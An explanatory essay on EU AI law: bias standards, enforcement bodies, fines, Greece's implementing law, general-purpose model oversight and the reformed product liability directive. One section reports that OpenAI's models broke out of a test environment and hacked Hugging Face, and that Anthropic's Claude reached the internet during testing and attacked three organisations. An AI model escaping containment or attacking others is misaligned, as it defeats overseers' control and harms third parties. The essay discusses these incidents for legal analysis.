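### Are private bodies deciding questions of rights?

A standard on bias has to specify how to measure unfairness in a hiring program. One possible measure compares how often men and women reach the shortlist. Another compares how often the program wrongly rejects qualified candidates from each group. These measures can conflict, and choosing between them is a decision about both equality and engineering.

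Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the standards were being written. It argued that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the public should be able to see who writes them. It wanted the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes published, and said a few large companies dominated the work.

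The European Commission replied that industry has the necessary expertise and is the main user of the standards. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers, and it checks each finished standard before publishing the reference. Governments and Parliament can object afterwards. The Commission cited a survey within the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. It refused to release working documents, saying that drafts have no legal effect and that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

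The European Ombudsman largely accepted this. On 25 November 2026, she found that the Commission had carried out a meaningful review and committed no maladministration, though she suggested ways to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

The Commission has a good answer to the claim that private bodies have the last word. It can refuse a standard, and a presumption under the AI Act does not stop a rejected applicant from suing under discrimination law. Its answer about who writes the standards is weaker. The Commission admitted that it could not see which companies the experts worked for, and a headcount is little evidence of who has the time to draft. It also said that it cannot interfere with technical content once a standard meets the legal requirements. On bias, that leaves the committee a good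 deal of discretion.

### Who supervises

Each member state names at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. National representatives meet in the European AI Board, which advises the Commission and tries to keep enforcement consistent. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

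Nikolinakos spends about twelve pages on the Board. Under the 2021 proposal, it would have consisted of the national supervisors and the European Data Protection Supervisor, and the Commission would have chaired it and controlled its agenda. Under the final Act, a member state's representative chairs the Board, and the AI Office attends without a vote. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the current chair is Jean Carberry. The Board is now more independent of the Commission and has more tasks, but it still cannot fine a company or overrule a national authority.

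The larger change is the AI Office, which was not in the 2021 draft. Parliament had wanted an independent EU body with its own legal personality, but the Office is a Commission department. Malik and Solaiman criticise the overlapping roles and unclear mandates of the Commission and the Office. The Act is open to this criticism because it defines the Office as a function of the Commission.

The AI Office also supervises some finished products. If a company builds a recruitment tool on its own general-purpose model, the Office is in principle the supervisor, whereas a national authority supervises the same tool if an independent vendor builds it on that model. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes that the 2026 amendments leave certain exceptions to national authorities.

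### When an authority finds a dangerous system

If a charity shows a national authority that the ranking program puts deaf applicants near the bottom, the authority can demand the documentation and training data, and also the source code if other ways of checking have proved insufficient. If it finds a breach, it orders the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall the program within 15 working days at most. If the vendor does nothing, the authority can ban the program in its own country and must inform the Commission and the other member states.

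They have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the program too. If anyone does, the Commission decides within six months of being notified. A program banned in Greece could therefore stay on sale in Germany for months, unless the German authority acts on its own. The periods are shorter for prohibited practices.

An authority can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It can review a provider's claim that a system is exempt from the high-risk rules, and a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules is subject to a fine.

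### Can people complain?

Nikolinakos examines whether people affected by an AI system can complain to an authority. The Commission's 2021 draft gave rejected applicants no such right. It dealt with providers and users, and the EU's data protection authorities called the absence of the people affected a "blind spot". The Council's 2022 text let anyone with reason to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority, which would handle the complaint under its own procedures. In 2023, Parliament also wanted people to be able to go to court if the authority ignored them for three months.

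The final Act is close to the Council's version. Anyone can complain, whether or not the system affected them personally, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. The Act gives the complainant no right to a decision and no special route to court, although national administrative law may offer one. The right to an explanation did survive from Parliament's text. If an employer relies on the ranking program's output for a decision that seriously affects an applicant, the applicant can ask what role the program played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right is probably more useful to most people than the right to complain, since an applicant who doesn't know how the program affected the outcome has little basis for a complaint.

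### Fines

For most companies the maximum is the fixed amount or the percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Commission, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €30 million or 6% | €35 million or 7% |
| Data governance for high-risk systems | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
| Most other duties | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
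| Misleading information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |
| General-purpose models | No rule | €15 million or 3% |

Legislators raised the maximum fine for prohibited practices and lowered the others. They made the steepest cut for data governance violations, which in the Commission's draft carried the same maximum as prohibited practices. For small and medium-sized companies, the final Act also caps fines at the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. A vendor with a turnover of €10 million that trains its ranking program on badly biased data can therefore be fined at most €300,000. Under the 2021 draft the maximum would have been €30 million, three times its turnover, although authorities would have had to consider the company's size.

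### Greece's Law 5321/2026 and the sandbox

Member states should have named their authorities by August 2025. On 21 June 2026, Greece published a draft law to implement the Act and took comments until 6 July (Bernitsas, *Greece Publishes Draft Law For EU AI Act Implementation*, 2026). Law 5321/2026 followed later that month.

The main supervisor in Greece is the Hellenic Data Protection Authority. It lists its tasks as market surveillance (covering prohibited practices, listed high-risk uses and transparency duties), complaint handling, and contact with the Commission. It will also act as notified body for certain high-risk systems, so it may have to investigate a product it approved itself. A Greek applicant would take a complaint about the ranking program to this authority.

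EETT, the telecoms regulator that Nikolinakos once advised, is the notifying authority. It also runs a centre that gives the other authorities training and technical guidance, according to PwC's *New national framework for the implementation of the AI Act in Greece* (2026). The Greek law adds rules of its own. Public bodies must declare every AI system they intend to use in a central register, and have until 31 December 2026 to declare those already in use. Removing the label from a deepfake can lead to imprisonment. Authorities publish sanctions with the offender's name and can charge a company that broke the rules for the investigation. Companies can challenge a sanction before the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court.

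The data protection authority and EETT will jointly run the Greek regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop and test AI under official supervision. A vendor could test its ranking program there, get advice on the rules and use the resulting report as evidence in its conformity assessment. If it follows the agreed plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith, it faces no fines under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. Sandboxes were optional for each country in the 2021 draft, but the final Act requires every country to have access to one, by August 2027 under the amended timetable.

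Companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. Under the Act, a test counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days, unless national law rules this out. Greece requires express written permission.

### The Commission and the model companies

General-purpose models do not go through a conformity assessment. The Commission has been able to enforce their providers' duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the provider to reduce risks, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines. It has not yet asked for harmonised standards on these models. A provider can follow a voluntary code of practice, but the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

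The first serious test of these powers involves OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies.

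Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, since it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. Much may depend on which models escaped. If a company was testing a model it already sold in the EU, the exemption is hard to invoke. If the model was unreleased, the Commission would have to argue that the duties attached to one product extend to experiments on its successor.

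## Who pays when AI causes harm

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, so people harmed by an AI system have to sue for compensation. Under most national rules, a defendant pays only if it was at fault. Nikolinakos, Kouvelou and Spyropoulos (2025) write in *TMT 2025*, Chambers's guide to technology law, that a claimant in Greece must prove fault, an illegal act and causation under the Civil Code.

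Nikolinakos's 2024 book starts from the mismatch between fault-based liability rules and AI. Suppose a delivery robot turns and hits a cyclist. If a courier had been driving, a court could ask what he saw and whether he braked in time. But the robot steered itself, so the company running it may not have been careless, and even the developers may be unable to explain why it turned.

Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, a producer pays for the damage its defective product causes, even if it was not at fault. But according to the publisher's summary of Nikolinakos's book, the rules don't cover some digital products, companies and kinds of damage, claimants struggle to prove a defect in a complex product, and thresholds and limits restrict what they can recover. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, adds that few cases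 reached the courts and claimants won even fewer.

### Parliament's answer in 2020

In October 2020, alongside its ethics proposal, Parliament adopted a request for a regulation on the liability of operators, meaning those who control the risk of running an AI system and benefit from it. An operator could be the hospital using a surgical robot or the company that supports the robot remotely with data and updates.

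Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable and required to carry insurance. Only force majeure (an extraordinary event beyond their control) would have excused them. In return, Parliament would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for serious non-material harm that led to a provable economic loss. The caps would have applied to each operation of the system, not to each victim. If a driverless bus had seriously injured 20 passengers, they would have shared at most €2 million, an average of €100,000 each.

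For all other AI, the operator would have been liable only if at fault, but the court would have presumed fault. To avoid liability, the operator would have had to show either that someone had activated the system without the operator's knowledge despite reasonable precautions, or that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed every available update.

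### The AI Liability Directive proposal

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a stricter product liability law for manufacturers and an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The second proposal left national definitions of fault unchanged and only made evidence easier to obtain and use. The Commission postponed the question of strict liability for operators to a later review.

Under its disclosure rule, a court could order a provider or user of a high-risk system to hand over evidence about the system. A person considering a lawsuit first had to ask the company for the evidence and, if it refused, show the court that the claim was plausible. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

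The proposal also included a rebuttable presumption, which a court accepts unless the other side disproves it. An AI case has two causal links: the defendant's fault must have affected the system's output, and the output must have caused the damage. The court would presume the first link if three conditions held:

- the claimant proved a breach of a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, or the court presumed one because the defendant withheld evidence
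- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output
- the claimant proved that the output caused the damage

For high-risk systems, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it applied only if the court found that the link was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

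Bertolini thinks the presumption is of little use because a claimant had to prove so much first. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, complained in 2022 that people would have better protection against a lawnmower that shredded their shoes than against a credit-scoring system that discriminated against them. Industry groups, by contrast, feared that disclosure would expose trade secrets and that the eased rules of proof in both proposals would in practice reverse the burden of proof.

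### What changed in product liability

The part of the plan covering manufacturers became law. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, keeps the basic rule from 1985 but changes much of the law around it.

| Subject | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Not mentioned | A product, whether on a device or in the cloud |
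| Who can be liable | Manufacturers, own-brand sellers and importers; suppliers if nobody can identify the producer | Also authorised representatives, fulfilment companies, businesses that substantially modify a product, and some online platforms |
| Psychological harm | Not mentioned | Covered if medically recognised |
| Lost or corrupted data | Not mentioned | Covered unless used for professional purposes |
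| Property damage | Only above a €500 threshold | No threshold |
| Total liability | States could cap it, at €70 million or more, for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect | No caps |
| Defects that arise after sale | A defence for the producer | No defence if they come from software or updates under the manufacturer's control |
| Evidence | No disclosure rule and no presumptions of defect or causation | Court-ordered disclosure and several presumptions |
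| Final deadline | 10 years | 10 years, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear |

The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

Information does not count as a product under the directive, and the EU's Court of Justice had already held in 2021 that a newspaper containing a harmful health tip was not defective. The directive doesn't clearly settle whether a chatbot that gives the same tip is defective. Its developer will probably argue that the tip is information, while the injured user will probably argue that software producing dangerous advice is itself defective.

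A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to learn after sale, its cybersecurity and foreseeable misuse. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. It must presume causation if a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.

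A further presumption applies in complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. She does not need to explain how the AI works to show the court that she faces this difficulty. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

### A household robot after an update

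Suppose a pensioner in Athens buys a laundry-carrying robot that came onto the market in 2027. Two years later, the manufacturer sends an update that changes how the robot detects obstacles. The next day, the robot drives into her on the stairs. She breaks a hip, and the robot crushes her €300 camera and is wrecked in the fall.

Under the 1985 rules, the manufacturer could argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory and that the defect arose later. Her camera would also have fallen below the €500 threshold. The new directive removes both obstacles. Because the manufacturer controls the updates, it remains responsible for the defects they introduce. It is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety.

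Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order disclosure of the update's test results and reports of similar accidents. A medical report and the date of the update would be a reasonable start. If the robot did not keep a log that a safety law required, the court may presume a defect for that reason alone.

She can recover medical costs, lost income and the value of the camera, as well as compensation for pain if national law allows it. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, so she would have to rely on the sales contract to recover the price of the robot. Bertolini regards this exclusion as a serious weakness because an expensive autonomous machine may be the largest loss in an accident.

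If the manufacturer is in China, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can sue the fulfilment company that stored and dispatched the robot. If no such company can be identified, she can ask the shop to name one or to name its own supplier, and the shop becomes liable if it does neither within a month. When several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

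The manufacturer can still try to defend itself by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This is harder for a connected robot, because the relevant period includes the time the manufacturer controls it, and ordinary testing might have exposed the fault. Member states may also exclude this defence for particular products. If the injured person had ignored a corrective update, the court could reduce their compensation. But if a hacker had exploited a security defect, the manufacturer would still owe the full amount.

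She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who could be held liable. The ten-year limit runs from when the robot came onto the market. A substantial modification starts a new period, but ordinary updates don't. If an ordinary update in the robot's twelfth year were faulty, she would therefore have no claim under the directive, even though the manufacturer still controlled the software.

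### A wrongly rejected job applicant

The program that ranks job applicants is software, so it is also a product. But if it wrongly rejects a qualified woman because of a career break, her main loss is a salary. That is pure economic loss, which the directive leaves to other laws, along with discrimination and privacy violations. Medically recognised depression could count as damage, but she would have to show that the program was unsafe, not just inaccurate, which would be difficult.

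Her better claim is for discrimination, usually against the employer. Under EU equality law, if she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. In Greece, the relevant statute is Law 4443/2016. Nikolinakos and colleagues also point to Law 4961/2022, which requires medium and large companies to keep a register of their AI systems and disclose the decision-making parameters of those that affect employees or consumers. If the program misused her personal data, she may also have a claim under data protection law.

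An ordinary mistake is harder to remedy. If the program overlooked her degree because of an unusual file format, it may have treated men and women equally badly. In that case, she would need to prove fault under general civil law, and some countries restrict claims for purely financial loss. German tort law, for example, usually doesn't compensate such losses when the defendant was merely negligent.

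The AI Liability Directive would have helped her obtain the vendor's records and connect poor data governance to the ranking. She would still have had to prove that the ranking cost her the job, and with 40 other qualified candidates she might have failed. Parliament's 2020 plan could have covered her financial loss without proof of fault, if recruitment software had been on its high-risk list.

### The withdrawal and the argument since

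In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" in its work programme, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. Emvalomenos (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, another Chambers guide, writes that the proposal was considered premature and likely to duplicate the new product rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive.

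The concern about duplication is reasonable in the robot example, where the owner already has a strong claim against the manufacturer, but it is weak in the job applicant example, because the product rules exclude the applicant's loss.

Bertolini's study, published in July 2025 after the announcement, compared four options. Withdrawal would leave each country to develop its own rules, but keeping the proposal unchanged would be worse, because it would add complexity, do little for victims and obstruct better legislation later. A fault-based rule written specifically for high-risk AI would be an improvement. Bertolini preferred strict liability for a single operator, who would insure against the risk and recover costs from other companies in the supply chain.

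This would spare victims from working out which company made the mistake. But a court would still have to decide whether the job applicant's rejection was wrongful, since rejecting someone is normally lawful.

The argument returned to Parliament in October 2026. According to Stanciuc, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back, which is close to the option Parliament's own study had ranked last. The AI Act does not provide for compensation, but Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that it already gave Europe a full rulebook.

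Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The new directive already treats AI much the same way when it injures someone. Her demand for liability during testing and development addresses a larger gap. The directive applies only once a product is on the market or in service, and only individuals can claim as victims. Both limits would rule out a claim by Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models hacked during a test.

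### Will there be more lawsuits?

According to the publisher's summary, Nikolinakos thinks the new regime could increase litigation risk and that its success depends on compensating victims fairly while fostering innovation. The withdrawal has since removed part of that risk, but several features of the surviving directive support his prediction. Claimants can now sue over small property losses, the caps have been removed, and disclosure may reveal evidence that claimants could not previously obtain. Consumer organisations can also bring cases for many people at once, which in Greece they do under Law 5019/2023, according to the same Chambers guide.

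The size of the increase is uncertain. Bertolini argues that the reform mostly changes procedure and leaves the old obstacles in place, especially the need to show that a product was unsafe. If this is right, manufacturers of physical machines will probably see more claims, while vendors of software that causes only financial loss will see little difference.

Companies fear that unpredictable claims will make insurance more expensive and discourage small firms from releasing products. The directive makes some allowance for this by requiring courts to protect trade secrets and by letting a small software company agree with a manufacturer using its code that the manufacturer will not pass on the cost of a claim. The injured person can still sue either company. Nikolinakos and colleagues note that Greek IT providers typically have general liability insurance, which can cover AI systems.

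Bertolini also disputes the idea that less liability necessarily means more innovation. Customers may not buy a product if they doubt that anyone will compensate them, and companies have trouble pricing a risk when the outcome of a lawsuit is unclear. This is a good argument for clear rules, but it doesn't show how generous the rules should be.

### The start date and late national laws

The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive covered only products marketed before that date, so neither covered products launched that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial software modification after the start date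 can bring them under the new rules.

Member states have until 9 December to adopt their own legislation, and some are late. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill to parliament. Januschewsky, who develops software in Austria, thinks the new liability matters more to small software businesses than the AI Act does. Rzeczpospolita's *AI, zegarek czy opaska monitorująca wprowadzi w błąd?* (2026) reports that Poland's justice ministry had published only an outline of its planned changes by late August.

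Greece had also not yet transposed the directive when Legal 500 published its 2026 guide to Greek technology law. The existing statute, Law 2251/1994, imposes strict liability but does not expressly treat stand-alone software as a product. The pensioner's robot is a product under either law, but someone injured by a defective health app would have a less certain claim under the Greek statute.

If a member state transposes the directive late, people generally cannot enforce it against a private company in the meantime. National courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot ignore a clear provision that excuses manufacturers for defects arising after sale. A victim who loses for that reason may be able to claim damages from the state instead.
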